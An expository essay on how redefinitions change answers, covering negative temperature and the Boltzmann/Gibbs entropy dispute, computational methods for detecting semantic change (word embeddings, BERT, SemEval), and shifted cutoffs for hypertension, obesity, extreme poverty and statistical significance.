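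$$\frac{1}{T} \approx \frac{k}{\varepsilon} \ln \frac{N-n}{n}$$

When a quarter of the nuclei are in the upper level, $T$ is about $0.91\,\varepsilon/k$. When half are, $1/T$ is zero and the temperature is infinite. When three quarters are, adding energy reduces the number of possible arrangements, and $T$ is about $-0.91\,\varepsilon/k$. Energy flows towards the larger $1/T$, so it flows from a body at negative temperature to any body at positive temperature. The body at negative temperature is therefore the hotter of the two, not colder than absolute zero.

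Edward Purcell and Robert Pound produced this state in 1951 by suddenly reversing the magnetic field around a crystal of lithium fluoride. For a few minutes, slightly more of the crystal's nuclei were in upper energy levels than lower ones, while the crystal as a whole stayed near room temperature.

Dunkel and Hilbert (2013), in *Inconsistent thermostatistics and negative absolute temperatures*, argue that negative temperatures come from a faulty definition of entropy. They prefer Josiah Willard Gibbs's definition, which counts all states with energy up to $E$, whereas Boltzmann's (the one above) counts only those near $E$. Gibbs's count never falls as energy rises, so his temperature is never negative. *On the dispute between Boltzmann and Gibbs entropy* (2016) shows that in very large systems the two temperatures are equal wherever Boltzmann's is positive, and that Gibbs's is infinite wherever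 Boltzmann's is negative.

In *Gibbs, Boltzmann, and negative temperatures* (2014), Frenkel and Warren object that under Gibbs's definition, two bodies in thermal equilibrium can have different temperatures. Suppose one set has 100 nuclei and another has 200, each with three quarters of its nuclei in the upper level. When in contact, the sets exchange no energy on average, and their Boltzmann temperatures are almost equal. But the Gibbs temperature of the smaller set is about 5 million $\varepsilon/k$ and that of the larger is about 3.5 trillion. *In defence of negative temperature* (2015) adds that heat can flow from a lower Gibbs temperature to a higher one. In this example, it does so if the smaller set has 80 nuclei in the upper level instead of 75.

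For large systems the objection seems decisive, since the main purpose of temperature is to predict which way heat flows. The 2021 review *Statistical Mechanics of Systems with Negative Temperature* mainly uses Boltzmann's definition for a similar reason.

### One atom, one nucleus

Gibbs's definition has a better case in very small systems. For $N$ atoms of a simple gas in an isolated box, with total energy $E$, the two definitions give

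$$kT_{\text{Boltzmann}} = \frac{E}{\tfrac{3}{2}N - 1}, \qquad kT_{\text{Gibbs}} = \frac{E}{\tfrac{3}{2}N}$$

The Boltzmann and Gibbs temperatures differ by less than 0.1% for a thousand atoms, but by a factor of three for a single atom. If the atom can move only along a line, its Boltzmann temperature is negative, although the atom is nothing like Purcell and Pound's crystal. *Boltzmann vs Gibbs* (2015) notes that the textbook relation between temperature and average energy always holds for Gibbs's version but fails for Boltzmann's when there are only one or two particles. Neither version reliably predicts which way energy will flow when the atom meets something else, because a single collision can change the atom's energy completely.

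An isolated nucleus with two levels is worse still. It has one state at each energy, so there is no curve whose slope could be its temperature. (A nucleus in contact with a large body is different, because physicists can give it the temperature of that body.)

Now suppose someone points at Purcell and Pound's crystal just after the field has reversed and asks, "Is this hotter than boiling water?"

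| What the question is about | Technique | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The crystal as a whole | Touch it with a thermometer | No, it is near room temperature |
| The magnetic energy of its nuclei | Compare the numbers in the upper and lower levels | Yes, it is hotter than anything at a positive temperature |
| One nucleus, isolated from the rest | None | No answer |

The people who answer no and those who answer yes agree on the facts. They may even agree on the definition, since $1/T = dS/dE$ gives room temperature for the vibrating atoms and a negative temperature for the nuclei. The vibrations and the nuclei exchange energy so slowly that each has its own temperature for a few minutes.

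### Should scientists split the word?

One remedy is to stop using the shared word. Taylor and Vickers (2016), in *Conceptual fragmentation and the rise of eliminativism*, recommend this only in some contexts. They argue that the case for dropping a term gets stronger the more theoretical roles it has and the more heavily an argument depends on it. They single out questions about whether something counts as an X, such as "Is Pluto a planet?" Materials scientists could keep "hard" for conversation but write "scratchability" or "dentability" where the difference matters.

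Writers who keep an existing word and define it can still be misunderstood. Taylor and Vickers give the example of the philosopher Mathias Frisch, who argued that classical electrodynamics is an inconsistent theory and said what he meant by "theory". Other philosophers still read their own sense into the word and told him he was wrong. Ordinary English sometimes already has separate words for different cases. Milkov (2010), reviewing Wilson's book in *Mark Wilson, Wandering Significance*, notes that fish goes putrid, butter rancid and eggs addled, and that nobody seems to suffer from the lack of a single technical term.

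Wilson doubts that people who work with materials will ever give up the word "hardness". Novick and Haueis go further and argue that the shared word is useful because of the reasoning strategy attached to it. When manufacturers needed to test plastics, they knew from this strategy what sort of test to look for, even though the usual tests for metals did not suit plastics well.

The best historical case in *Conceptual Patchworks and Conceptual Housekeeping* (Novick and Haueis, 2021) is "homology", the biologists' term for a correspondence between body parts due to shared ancestry, such as that between a bat's wing and a mole's forelimb. In the late 1960s some biologists began to use "sequence homology" for the degree of similarity between two proteins or stretches of DNA. Critics immediately objected that similarity is not ancestry. Defenders replied that, with the techniques they had, similarity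 was the best available guide to ancestry in molecules. The usage lasted until 1987, when eleven scientists attacked it in the journal *Cell* with much the same arguments. By then, better sequencing let biologists identify corresponding sequences even when they were dissimilar. Novick and Haueis conclude that a term's structure alone can't show whether it needs tidying up, and that tolerance is the right default.

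Biologists managed despite the ambiguity, but the history does not show that they benefited from it. They could have compared the same molecules for the same purpose and called what they found "sequence similarity". According to Gouvêa and Brigandt, Novick herself argued in 2023 that such complexity may bring no net benefit and may persist only because it is too much trouble to remove. The same could be true of "gene". A shared word seems more likely to help while researchers are still looking for a test than after they have several. Once two tests give opposite answers to a question, Taylor and Vickers have the stronger argument for that question, whether or not the word is kept elsewhere.

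### What the questioner has to add

Engineers have kept the word "hardness" but attach the test method to the number. A result written "600 HBW 1/30/20" is a Brinell hardness of 600, measured with a tungsten carbide ball 1 millimetre across, under a load of 30 kilograms, held for 20 seconds. Someone who asks whether one blade is harder than another can get a single answer by naming a test, but the right test depends on their purpose. A cook who wants a knife to stay sharp may learn more from a wear test than from a Rockwell number.

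A question about temperature needs to specify more than the method. "Is it hotter than boiling water, judged by which way energy would flow?" still has two answers for Purcell and Pound's crystal until the questioner specifies the domain, by saying whether "it" means the vibrating atoms or the nuclear spins. Scale matters too, because a definition that works for a billion billion nuclei may give nothing usable for one. No further detail will give an isolated nucleus a temperature that predicts heat flow, so someone interested in it would do better to ask which energy level it is in.

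## Can changes of meaning be measured from texts?

Historians traced most of the changes in "planet" and "gene" by reading old texts closely. A system that learns from millions of books would need to find such changes automatically. Counting phrases, as Metzger and colleagues did with "minor planet" and "asteroid", requires knowing in advance which phrases to count. Computational linguists have therefore developed methods that compare all the contexts in which a word appears.

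### A word as a list of numbers

These methods assume that words with similar meanings have similar neighbours. In the simplest version, a program counts how often each word in a collection of texts occurs within, say, four words of every other word. "Planet" often occurs near "orbit" and "star", and "seed" near "soil" and "plant". The counts for each word form a long list of numbers, called a vector.

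Words like "the" occur near everything, so the program usually replaces each count with a measure of how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance. It then compresses each list from many thousands of numbers to a few hundred. Another program, word2vec, starts with random vectors and adjusts them until each word's vector predicts its neighbours well. Either way, the results are known as word embeddings. The individual numbers in an embedding usually have no clear meaning, but words with similar neighbours get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of the difference between two vectors $x$ and $y$ is their cosine distance:

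$$\text{dist}(x, y) = 1 - \frac{x \cdot y}{\lVert x \rVert\, \lVert y \rVert}$$

The cosine distance between two vectors is 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they point in opposite directions.

### Lining up two decades

Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2016), in *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change*, trained separate vectors for each decade, using six collections of text in English, French, German and Chinese. The vectors from two decades are not directly comparable, because training settles only how a decade's vectors lie relative to each other. The whole set may come out turned in any direction. Hamilton and colleagues therefore looked for the rotation that brings the earlier set as close as possible to the later one:

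$$R = \arg\min_{Q^\top Q = I} \lVert Q\,W_1 - W_2 \rVert_F$$

Here $W_1$ and $W_2$ contain the earlier and later vectors, with one column for each word. The condition $Q^\top Q = I$ allows only rotations and reflections, which leave the distances between vectors from the same decade unchanged. The expression to minimise is the square root of the sum of all the squared differences. This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which has an exact solution.

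An invented example with two numbers per word shows why the rotation matters. In the early twentieth century "broadcast" still meant scattering seed, and it later came to mean transmitting signals. Suppose "seed" and "signal" kept their meanings, but the later set of vectors came out turned by 90 degrees:

| Word | 1900s | 1900s, rotated | 1990s | Distance before rotation | Distance after rotation |
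|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seed | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1.00 | 0 |
| signal | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | 1.00 | 0 |
| broadcast | (0.96, 0.28) | (−0.28, 0.96) | (−0.96, 0.28) | 1.84 | 0.46 |

Before the rotation, every word seems to have changed. Afterwards, only "broadcast" has. (With just three words, "broadcast" would pull the best rotation away from 90 degrees. In a real vocabulary, thousands of stable words prevent this.)

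Hamilton and colleagues first tried the method on 28 known shifts, such as "gay" moving away from "happy" and towards "lesbian". On English Google Books, the word2vec vectors moved in the right direction every time, and 89% of the movements were statistically significant. Finding unknown changes was harder. Of the ten words in English fiction that moved furthest between the 1900s and the 1990s, the researchers judged that seven had really changed meaning. One was "wanting", which had mostly meant "lacking" and now mostly expresses desire. "Romance" was on the list because some scanned books had advertisements on their covers. Another method picked out "male", which has kept its meaning but now often appears in discussions of gender equality.

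### Two laws and a shuffled library

Hamilton and colleagues then proposed two laws of semantic change. The law of conformity is that frequent words change more slowly than rare ones. The law of innovation is that, at equal frequency, words with more senses change faster. Both patterns appeared in all four languages.

In *Outta Control*, Dubossarsky, Grossman and Weinshall (2017) tested the laws on texts in which no meaning could have changed. They took 10 million five-word snippets per year from English fiction of 1900 to 1999 and shuffled them so that each artificial "decade" contained the same mixture of years. Words still received positive change scores, and rare words still seemed to change faster. The correlation between a word's frequency and its change score was −0.748 in the real decades and −0.747 in the shuffled ones.

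Much of the effect comes from sampling. The vector of a rare word is computed from few examples, so it differs between samples even if the word's meaning doesn't. Compression made this worse because it distorted the vectors of rare words more than those of common ones. In a statistical model, frequency accounted for 67% of the variation in change scores in the real texts and 56% in the shuffled ones. Adding the number of senses raised these figures only to 68% and 60%. Dubossarsky also tested his own proposed law, that typical members of a category change more slowly, and found it much weaker than he had claimed.

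Some of the frequency effect may be real, since the original texts showed a little more of it than the shuffled ones. But it may have little to do with time. The survey *Diachronic word embeddings and semantic shifts* (2018) notes that the law of conformity also appears when researchers compare texts by different political actors or in different genres. It calls the existence of such laws an open question.

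### One vector for each occurrence

A single vector per decade combines all of a word's senses. Newer methods use language models such as BERT, which learns by filling in missing words from the text on both sides. BERT gives "planet" one vector in "save the planet" and a different one in "the planet orbits a red star". Each period then has a set of vectors for the word, and researchers have to decide how to compare the sets from two periods.

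Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Rethinking Metrics for Lexical Semantic Change Detection*, compare several measures. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of vectors from the two periods, the average pairwise distance is

$$\text{APD}(A, B) = \frac{1}{|A|\,|B|} \sum_{a \in A} \sum_{b \in B} \text{dist}(a, b)$$

The prototype distance (PRT) averages the vectors within each period and measures the distance between the two averages. Goworek and Dubossarsky propose the average minimum distance (AMD), which pairs each use with the most similar use from the other period and averages the distances between the pairs, in both directions.

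These measures can rank the same words differently. Suppose uses with the same sense have distance 0 and uses with different senses have distance 1:

| Word | APD | PRT | AMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equally common senses in both periods | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| One sense at first, then a new sense in 10% of uses | 0.10 | 0.006 | 0.05 |

The first word hasn't changed, yet APD scores it five times as high as the second. PRT ranks the two words correctly but barely detects the new sense. AMD also ranks them correctly, and its two directions show whether a word gained or lost a sense. Real vectors are much noisier than these, so finding the best measure requires testing.

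Researchers can also ask a chatbot whether a word means the same thing in two sentences. In *Computational conceptual history of scientific concepts*, Zichert and Simons (2026) report that a 2025 study tried many ways of prompting ChatGPT and found that BERT-like models still did better, especially for changes over short periods. This may not hold for the much stronger chatbots of late 2026.

A better chatbot could still read today's meanings into old texts. Simons, Zichert and Wüthrich (2025), in *Large Language Models for History, Philosophy, and Sociology of Science*, warn that models trained mostly on recent writing may flatten historical differences. Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026), in *HALTT*, met this problem when they compiled a list of ordinary words that have become insults, such as "snowflake". Language models tend to classify words that are offensive only today as if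 they had always been offensive. So in one step, the researchers gave the model only the dictionary definitions, without the word or its dates. Another remedy is to use models trained only on old texts.

### A shared test

Until 2020, researchers mostly tested their methods on different words and texts. In *SemEval-2020 Task 1*, Schlechtweg, McGillivray and colleagues (2020) gave them a common test in English, German, Latin and Swedish. For each language, they chose two periods and a few dozen words, about half of which they expected to have changed meaning.

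For the three modern languages, annotators read pairs of sentences containing the same word and rated how closely the two uses were related, from 1 (unrelated) to 4 (identical). A program then grouped the uses into senses in a way that conflicted with as few ratings as possible. For Latin, annotators instead compared each use with dictionary definitions. The whole project took about 100,000 judgements.

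The first task was to say which words had gained or lost a sense, and the score was the proportion of correct answers. The second was to rank the words by how much they had changed. The organisers measured the true amount of change from the share of uses that each sense had in the two periods, $P$ and $Q$:

$$G = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} D(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D(Q \,\|\, M)}, \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

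Here $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. $G$ is 0 if the shares stay the same and 1 if the two periods have no sense in common. The organisers illustrate the tasks with the word "cell", which means a chamber in 12 early uses, a biological cell in 18 and a phone in none. The later counts are 4, 11 and 18, so "cell" has gained a sense, and $G$ is about 0.60. A word can also have a high $G$ without gaining or losing a sense, if a rare sense becomes the main one.

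The score for the second task was the correlation between a system's ranking and the true ranking, where 1 is a perfect match and guessing gives about 0. Thirty-three teams took part. The best averages over the four languages were 69% correct on the first task and a correlation of 0.53 on the second. Answering "no change" every time would have scored 58% on the first task. Methods that gave each word a single vector mostly beat those that gave each occurrence its own vector, which surprised the organisers. Many systems gave rare words higher change scores, even though the organisers had balanced the test words for frequency.

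Methods with one vector per occurrence have since pulled ahead. The best known is XL-LEXEME, a language model with extra training in judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Phan-Tat, Heylen and colleagues (2026), in *Transparent Semantic Change Detection with Dependency-Based Profiles*, list its scores on the ranking task:

| Language | Periods compared | Words | Best score in 2020 | XL-LEXEME |
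|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1810–1860 and 1960–2010 | 37 | 0.436 | 0.757 |
| German | 1800–1899 and 1946–1990 | 48 | 0.725 | 0.877 |
| Latin | 200 BC–AD 1 and AD 1–2000 | 40 | 0.462 | −0.056 |
| Swedish | 1790–1830 and 1895–1903 | 31 | 0.604 | 0.754 |

*Improving Interpretability of Lexical Semantic Change with Neurobiological Features* (2026) reports a slightly higher English score, 0.774, for a system called SDML. With only 37 words, the uncertainty range for XL-LEXEME's 0.757 is roughly 0.57 to 0.87, so the difference could easily be chance. Across seven languages, Goworek and Dubossarsky averaged 0.694 using XL-LEXEME with a variant of their measure that pairs uses one to one, compared with 0.635 for APD and 0.643 for PRT.

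### Problems with the test

In *Evaluating the Evaluator*, Phan-Tat, Heylen and colleagues (2026) question how much these scores mean. The test treats a word's meaning as a list of separate senses, though many uses fall between senses and meanings often shift gradually. It also compares only two periods, so it can't show when a change began or whether it later reversed.

Some of the texts are in poor condition too. In a sample of 100 lines from the earlier Swedish period, Phan-Tat and colleagues found 212 words that the scanning software had misread. In the English texts, the software that reduces words to their basic forms treated "landing" in "they sail round an island without landing" as the noun "land". The researchers also think the official answer for the German word "Seminar", that it gained no sense, is wrong. They found strong evidence that its meaning had shifted from a university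 department to a course. The test still has some use, but small differences between scores probably mean very little.

Picking out changed words from a whole vocabulary is a more realistic task. Umarova, Lee and Kim (2025) tested it in *Current Semantic-change Quantification Methods Struggle with Discovery in the Wild*, comparing posts from 2011–2013 with posts from 2017 on an online forum for Liverpool Football Club supporters. People checked the 15 highest-scoring words from each method, and for most methods, fewer than half had changed meaning. The researchers had already removed names, which often scored highly. One was "Torres", which still referred to the same player after he left the club, although people wrote different things about him.

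### Scientific terms and concept creep

Historians of science have begun to use these methods on technical terms. *Meaning at the Planck scale?* (2024) follows more than 300,000 uses of "Planck" in physics papers over three decades. The word can refer to the physicist Max Planck, the units named after him or a space telescope, among other things. Its use shifted most in 1997 and 2013, which matches milestones for the telescope. By the end of the period, papers used "Planck" for the telescope about twice as often as for the units. The method detected a new sense, but the older senses did not change, so a sentence about Planck units still means what it did in 1990.

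Zichert also led a study of "virtual", as in "virtual particle", in physics texts from 1924 to 2022. The researchers checked the vectors against a list of the nouns that "virtual" most often described. Zichert and Simons recommend such cross-checks because a concept is more than a word. Scientists also express concepts in diagrams, formulas and instruments, which a program that reads only text will miss.

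Psychologists have applied the same tools to words for harm. In 2016 Nick Haslam introduced the term "concept creep" for the way concepts such as trauma and bullying come to cover more cases while keeping their core definition. One measure of concept creep is a word's breadth, or how widely the vectors of its uses in a single year are spread out.

Baes and Haslam (2026), in *Threshold-Calibrated Word Sense Disambiguation*, applied this measure to 109,940 sentences containing "schizophrenia" in American news reports from 1985 to 2025. Breadth rose, and so did the average pairwise distance from the uses of 1985. To check whether more people were using the word for a split personality (a common mistake) or as a metaphor for contradiction, Baes and Haslam had a language model write examples of each sense, then compared the real sentences with these examples. They used human judgements to decide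 how close a match had to be. The shares of the senses stayed stable, with the psychiatric sense dominant throughout, so journalists seem to have written about the same illness in more varied contexts.

The result is more convincing for the metaphor than for the split-personality sense. The typical vectors for the psychiatric and split-personality senses were almost identical (cosine similarity of about 0.999), so the method may have had trouble telling them apart.

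Greater breadth is weak evidence of concept creep. If newspapers start to cover the housing problems of people with schizophrenia, the breadth of "schizophrenia" will probably rise even though the word still applies to the same people. Breadth also doesn't show whether people have started to apply a word to milder cases. To check for that, researchers look at how emotionally intense the neighbouring words are. Haslam and others did this for "anxiety" and "depression" in 2023. They expected the neighbouring words to have become milder, but found that they had become more severe.

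### "Planet" before and after 2006

A high change score that survives a shuffled control is good evidence that a word's neighbours have changed, but not that its meaning has. In *Dynamic Bernoulli Embeddings for Language Evolution* (2017), the word whose vector moved furthest in US Senate speeches between 1858 and 2009 was "Iraq". Senators had new reasons to talk about Iraq, but that doesn't mean they gave the word a new sense. New beliefs can have the same effect. Once astronomers learned that Pluto has glaciers, "Pluto" began to appear near "glacier", though it still referred to the same body. A change in the mix of texts, such as more news and less fiction, can also move a word's vector.

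"Planet" would be a good test, because its official definition changed on a known day in August 2006. No one seems to have published a comparison of its vectors before and after that date. The closest work, *BERT's Conceptual Cartography* (2024), sorts uses of "planet" but doesn't compare dates. A clustering program found four groups, and a closer look at the sentences suggested six kinds of use. Only one of the six was astronomical discussion, and the others included saving the planet, television and exaggeration.

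In an invented example, 2% of sentences containing "planet" concern Pluto's status or the number of planets, and after 2006 their vectors are at right angles to what they were before. If all the other vectors stay the same, the average vector for "planet" moves by a cosine distance of only about 0.0002. If instead the share of sentences about planets of other stars rises from 10% to 50%, and their vectors are at right angles to the rest, the average moves by about 0.22, roughly a thousand times as far, without any change of definition. Astronomers have found thousands of such planets since the 1990s, so a large shift in the average vector around 2006 would more likely reflect those discoveries than the vote.

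The vector for "Pluto" would probably move more, because a larger share of the sentences about Pluto discuss its status. The vector for "kilogram" should hardly have moved outside specialist papers when the unit was redefined in 2019, since the new kilogram matched the old one. A small shift in a word's vector is therefore poor evidence that its definition has stayed the same.

Simpler methods may be more useful for a change like the one in 2006. Phan-Tat and colleagues count the words that appear in each grammatical relation to a target word. For "plane", they found that "horizontal" and "vertical" became less common over time and "military" became more common, as the word came to refer mostly to aircraft rather than flat surfaces. The method scored only 0.277 on the English ranking task, but it shows what changed. For "planet", counting how often writers put "nine" or "eight" before "planets"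 when describing the solar system would probably reveal the new definition within a few years.

Such a count still wouldn't show what "planet" meant in most individual sentences. An astronomer could have written "The planet formed from dust around the young Sun" in 1990 or in 2026, and neither the neighbouring words nor the vector would show whether the astronomer's definition included Pluto.

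## How much can an answer move when only the definition changes?

The body responsible for a redefinition publishes the new definition and its date, so nobody needs to search millions of books to find the change. But anyone who compares figures from before and after that date has to know how much of the difference comes from the definition. The 2006 vote on the definition of a planet changed the number of planets by one. New definitions in medicine and economics can change a count by millions, because many of them place a cutoff on a continuous measurement.

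### Moving a cutoff

Suppose people have a condition if some measurement $X$ is above a cutoff $c$, and let $F(c)$ be the share of the population at or below $c$. The prevalence of the condition, meaning the share of people who have it, is then

$$P(X > c) = 1 - F(c)$$

Lowering the cutoff $c$ by a small amount $\delta$ adds everyone between $c - \delta$ and $c$. Their share of the population is about $\delta f(c)$, where $f(c)$ is the density of the population at $c$, so a small change in the cutoff affects the answer most when many people are close to it.

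Take systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a reading, and suppose it follows a normal distribution with a mean of 125 and a standard deviation of 18. About 20% of people are above 140 and about 39% are above 130. Lowering the cutoff by 10 points nearly doubles the prevalence, although nobody's blood pressure has changed. Lowering it from 180 to 170 adds only about half a percentage point. (In relative terms the second change is larger, from 0.11% to 0.62%, so a headline could truthfully announce five times as many cases.)

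### High blood pressure

In November 2017, two American heart associations lowered their cutoffs for hypertension, or high blood pressure, from 140/90 to 130/80 (Al Kibria, 2019, *Racial/ethnic disparities in prevalence, treatment, and control of hypertension among US adults*). The second number is the pressure between heartbeats, and reaching either cutoff is enough for a diagnosis.

Paul Muntner and colleagues based their estimates for the United States on a national survey in *Potential impacts of the 2017 American College of Cardiology/American Heart Association high blood pressure guideline*. Researchers made the same comparison for Korea in *Blood Pressure Control and Cardiovascular Outcomes*, for Iran in *Insight into blood pressure targets for universal coverage of hypertension services*, and for Nigeria in *Prevalence of hypertension and blood pressure profile amongst urban-dwelling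 adults in Nigeria*.

| Population | Hypertension, older definition | Hypertension, 2017 definition |
|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2011–2014 | 31.9% | 45.6% |
| Korean adults | 30.4% | 49.2% |
| Iranians aged 25 and over | 29.9% | 53.7% |
| Urban Nigerians | 27.5% | 56.0% |

Prevalence in the four populations was within five points of each other under the older definitions, but the new definition raised it by 14 points in the United States and 28 in Nigeria. Knowing the old prevalence is therefore not enough to predict the new one, because the increase depends on how many people have readings between the two sets of cutoffs.

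European guidelines still set the cutoff at 140/90. A person with a reading of 134/78 therefore has hypertension by the American definition but not by the European one.

### Statistical significance

Researchers have also proposed moving a cutoff for their own results. A p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no real effect. By convention, a result is statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. In 2017 Daniel Benjamin and 71 colleagues proposed a cutoff of 0.005 for claims of new discoveries and the label "suggestive" for results between the two cutoffs.

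Suppose scientists run 1,100 experiments, of which 100 test for an effect that exists. Each of those 100 has an 80% chance of reaching significance at a threshold of 0.05. At a threshold of 0.005, that chance falls to about 50%.

| Cutoff | Real effects detected | False alarms | All significant results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 80 | 50 | 130 |
| 0.005 | 50 | 5 | 55 |

The same experiments give 130 significant results with the 0.05 cutoff and 55 with the stricter one. The case for the stricter cutoff is that it reduces the share of significant results that are false alarms from 38% to 9%, but it also misses 30 more real effects. Keeping the chance of detecting a real effect at 80% would take about 70% more participants. Daniël Lakens and colleagues replied in 2018 that researchers should choose and justify a cutoff for each study. Most fields have kept 0.05. If they switched, an old paper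 that called a result with a p-value of 0.03 "significant" would still be correct by the old definition.

### Obesity

A redefinition can also change what people measure. Doctors have usually diagnosed obesity by body mass index (BMI), which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. In January 2025 a commission convened by a *Lancet* journal proposed a definition that also uses waist measurements or body fat. A person can meet it with:

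- a high BMI and at least one high waist measurement, or a BMI above 40
- at least two high waist measurements (such as waist size and the ratio of waist to height), whatever their BMI
- excess body fat on a scan or similar test.

Fourman, Awwad and colleagues (2025), in *Implications of a New Obesity Definition Among the All of Us Cohort*, applied the first two routes to 301,026 American volunteers. The share with obesity rose from 42.9% to 68.6%, as 78,047 people gained the diagnosis and 678 lost it. More than a fifth of those who gained it had a normal or low BMI.

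*The impact of the Lancet Commission definition of obesity on its prevalence* reports that prevalence in a Chinese cohort fell from 44.5% to 33.8% among men and from 26.7% to 24.1% among women. For these figures the researchers required both a high BMI and a large waist, so the new definition could only remove people. Fourman and colleagues also counted people with high waist measurements and a lower BMI. Both studies attribute their definition to the commission, so even "obesity as the Lancet commission defined it" could mean either one.

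The commission also separates "clinical" obesity, in which excess fat accompanies organ damage or physical limitation, from "preclinical" obesity. Fourman and colleagues found clinical obesity in 36.1% of their participants. *Unpacking adiposity* cites an analysis of a national survey that found it in 9.7% of American adults. The paper describes the category's usefulness as doubtful for now.

### Three dollars a day

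In June 2025 the World Bank raised its line for extreme poverty from $2.15 to $3.00 a day. Its estimate of how many people were extremely poor in 2022 rose from 713 million to 838 million. The amounts are in international dollars, which adjust for price differences between countries, and the new line uses prices from 2021 instead of 2017.

The World Bank sets the line at the median national poverty line of low-income countries. Its *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025) estimates that new price data alone would have raised the line to about $2.50. Most of the remaining 50 cents of the increase came from higher national lines. Several countries, mostly in West Africa, had improved their household surveys, recorded more consumption and raised their poverty lines to match. The Bank therefore presents the higher line as a better measure of the cost of basic needs rather than a more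 ambitious standard.

Our World in Data's *$3 a day* (2025) separates the effect of the line from that of the data, using estimates for 2024:

| Data on prices and incomes | Poverty line | People in extreme poverty |
|---|---|---|
| Old | $2.15 | 692 million |
| New | $2.38, the old line adjusted for US inflation | 540 million |
| New | $3.00 | 817 million |

The new data reduced the count by about 150 million, and the higher line then added about 280 million. The published increase of 125 million is the net result. The reduction comes from both new price data and new household surveys, especially India's, and the calculation doesn't separate their effects.

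Marques (2025), in *The Impact of 2021 PPPs on the Analysis of Income and Poverty*, notes that moving a poverty line has the largest effect where many households have incomes close to it. This probably helps explain why the update to 2021 PPPs raised the extreme poverty rate for 1990 by 6 percentage points but the rate for 2022 by only 1.5. The update also raised the estimated number of people who escaped extreme poverty between those years from 1.3 to 1.5 billion, so a new definition can change a trend as well as a level.

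Mixing the two poverty lines can reverse the apparent trend. The World Bank's *Poverty* page puts the number of extremely poor people in 2026 at 811 million. Someone who compares this with the older figure of 713 million for 2022 would conclude that the number had risen by nearly 100 million, but it has fallen slightly from the 2022 figure of 838 million under the newer line.

### When both groups improve and nobody does

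Reclassifying people can also distort comparisons between groups. Doctors sort cancer patients into stages by how far the tumour has spread. In this invented example, seven patients survive the number of months shown. The patient who survives 20 months has a small secondary tumour that only a new scanner can find.

| Scanner | Tumour seems localised | Average | Tumour has spread | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
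| Old | 60, 50, 40, 20 | 42.5 | 12, 8, 4 | 8 |
| New | 60, 50, 40 | 50 | 20, 12, 8, 4 | 11 |

Average survival rises in both groups, although every patient lives as long as before and the average for all seven stays at 27.7 months. The patient who moved had the shortest survival in the old group and has the longest in the new one. This is stage migration, also called the Will Rogers phenomenon after a joke attributed to the American comedian, that people who moved from Oklahoma to California made both states more intelligent on average (*The Will Rogers phenomenon, breast cancer and race*).

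Feinstein, Sosin and Wells (1985) introduced the name in *The Will Rogers Phenomenon*. They compared lung cancer patients first treated in 1977 with patients treated at the same hospitals between 1953 and 1964. Six-month survival was higher in the later group at every stage, but new imaging had revealed hidden secondary tumours in many patients, which moved them into a worse stage. Survival was also higher in the later group as a whole, which moving patients between stages cannot explain. The researchers found that the later patients had entered the records at a more favourable point in their illness. When they sorted both groups by symptoms, which don't depend on scanners, survival was similar.

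Redefining the stages has the same effect. *Relative prognostic value of TNM7 vs TNM6 in staging oesophageal cancer* reports that a revised staging system moved 11.9% of patients to a different stage and artificially changed survival rates in the early stages. The new stages still predicted outcomes better than the old ones.

Fourman and colleagues found that people with obesity by BMI developed diabetes at 2.6 times the rate of everyone else, and that the ratio was 3.2 under the new definition of obesity. Stage migration, the change in group averages when people are reclassified, is enough to explain the higher ratio, so it may not mean better prediction. If people without obesity by either definition have a risk of 1, the newly included people have a risk of about 2.1, and those with obesity by both definitions about 4. Moving the newly included people into the obesity group lowers the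 average risk among people without obesity from about 1.5 to 1, and among people with obesity from about 4 to 3.3. The ratio between the two groups therefore rises from about 2.6 to 3.3.

The risk in the middle group is better evidence for the new definition. These people developed diabetes at twice the rate of people without obesity and had about 55% more heart attacks, strokes and heart failure. BMI alone would have missed them, though a lower cutoff might have caught many of them.

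### Treatment benefit and overdiagnosis

The best reason to widen a definition is that the people it adds would benefit from treatment. A large American trial called SPRINT supported the lower blood pressure cutoff when it reported in 2015 that aiming for a systolic pressure below 120 instead of 140 reduced major cardiovascular events by about a quarter. But the trial enrolled only people aged 50 and over at increased risk, and the new definition also applies to healthy young adults. Among Iranians aged 25 to 34, the new definition raised the prevalence of hypertension from 7.3% to 30.7%.

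Critics worry about overdiagnosis, the diagnosis of conditions that would never have caused the person harm. People who are diagnosed only because a cutoff moved usually have less to gain from treatment than those already diagnosed. If a drug reduces everyone's risk by a quarter, treating 100 people with a 20% risk of a heart attack prevents five, while treating 100 with a 4% risk prevents one. The side effects may be just as common in both groups.

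The 2017 guideline partly avoids this problem by recommending drugs to only some of the people it reclassifies. Muntner and colleagues estimated that it raised the share of US adults with the diagnosis by nearly 14 percentage points, but the share who should take medication by only 1.9 points. The obesity commission similarly recommends less urgent care for preclinical obesity. Fourman and colleagues found no clear increase in deaths in that group over a few years of follow-up, which supports caution about treating preclinical obesity, but they did find that diabetes was more common.

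### Reporting under both definitions

A table showing how many people fall into each narrow band of blood pressure lets readers apply any cutoff. The World Bank's online poverty platform similarly lets users choose their own poverty line, and it still offers estimates based on the old prices.

Researchers can also report results under both definitions. Hwang and Laiteerapong (2026), in *Beyond BMI*, did this for American adults:

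| Period | Obesity by BMI | Obesity by the commission's criteria |
|---|---|---|
| 1999–2004 | 31% | 51% |
| 2021–2023 | 43% | 61% |

Obesity rose by 12 points under one definition and by 10 under the other. Someone who took the starting figure from an old report and the final figure from a new one would find a rise of 30 points.

Counting the people who meet a definition with several criteria requires all the relevant measurements for each person, not just a separate distribution for each measurement. If 39% of people reach the systolic cutoff and 35% reach the diastolic one, the share who reach at least one could be anywhere from 39% to 74%. Similarly, nobody can apply the waist criteria to an old survey that recorded only height and weight.

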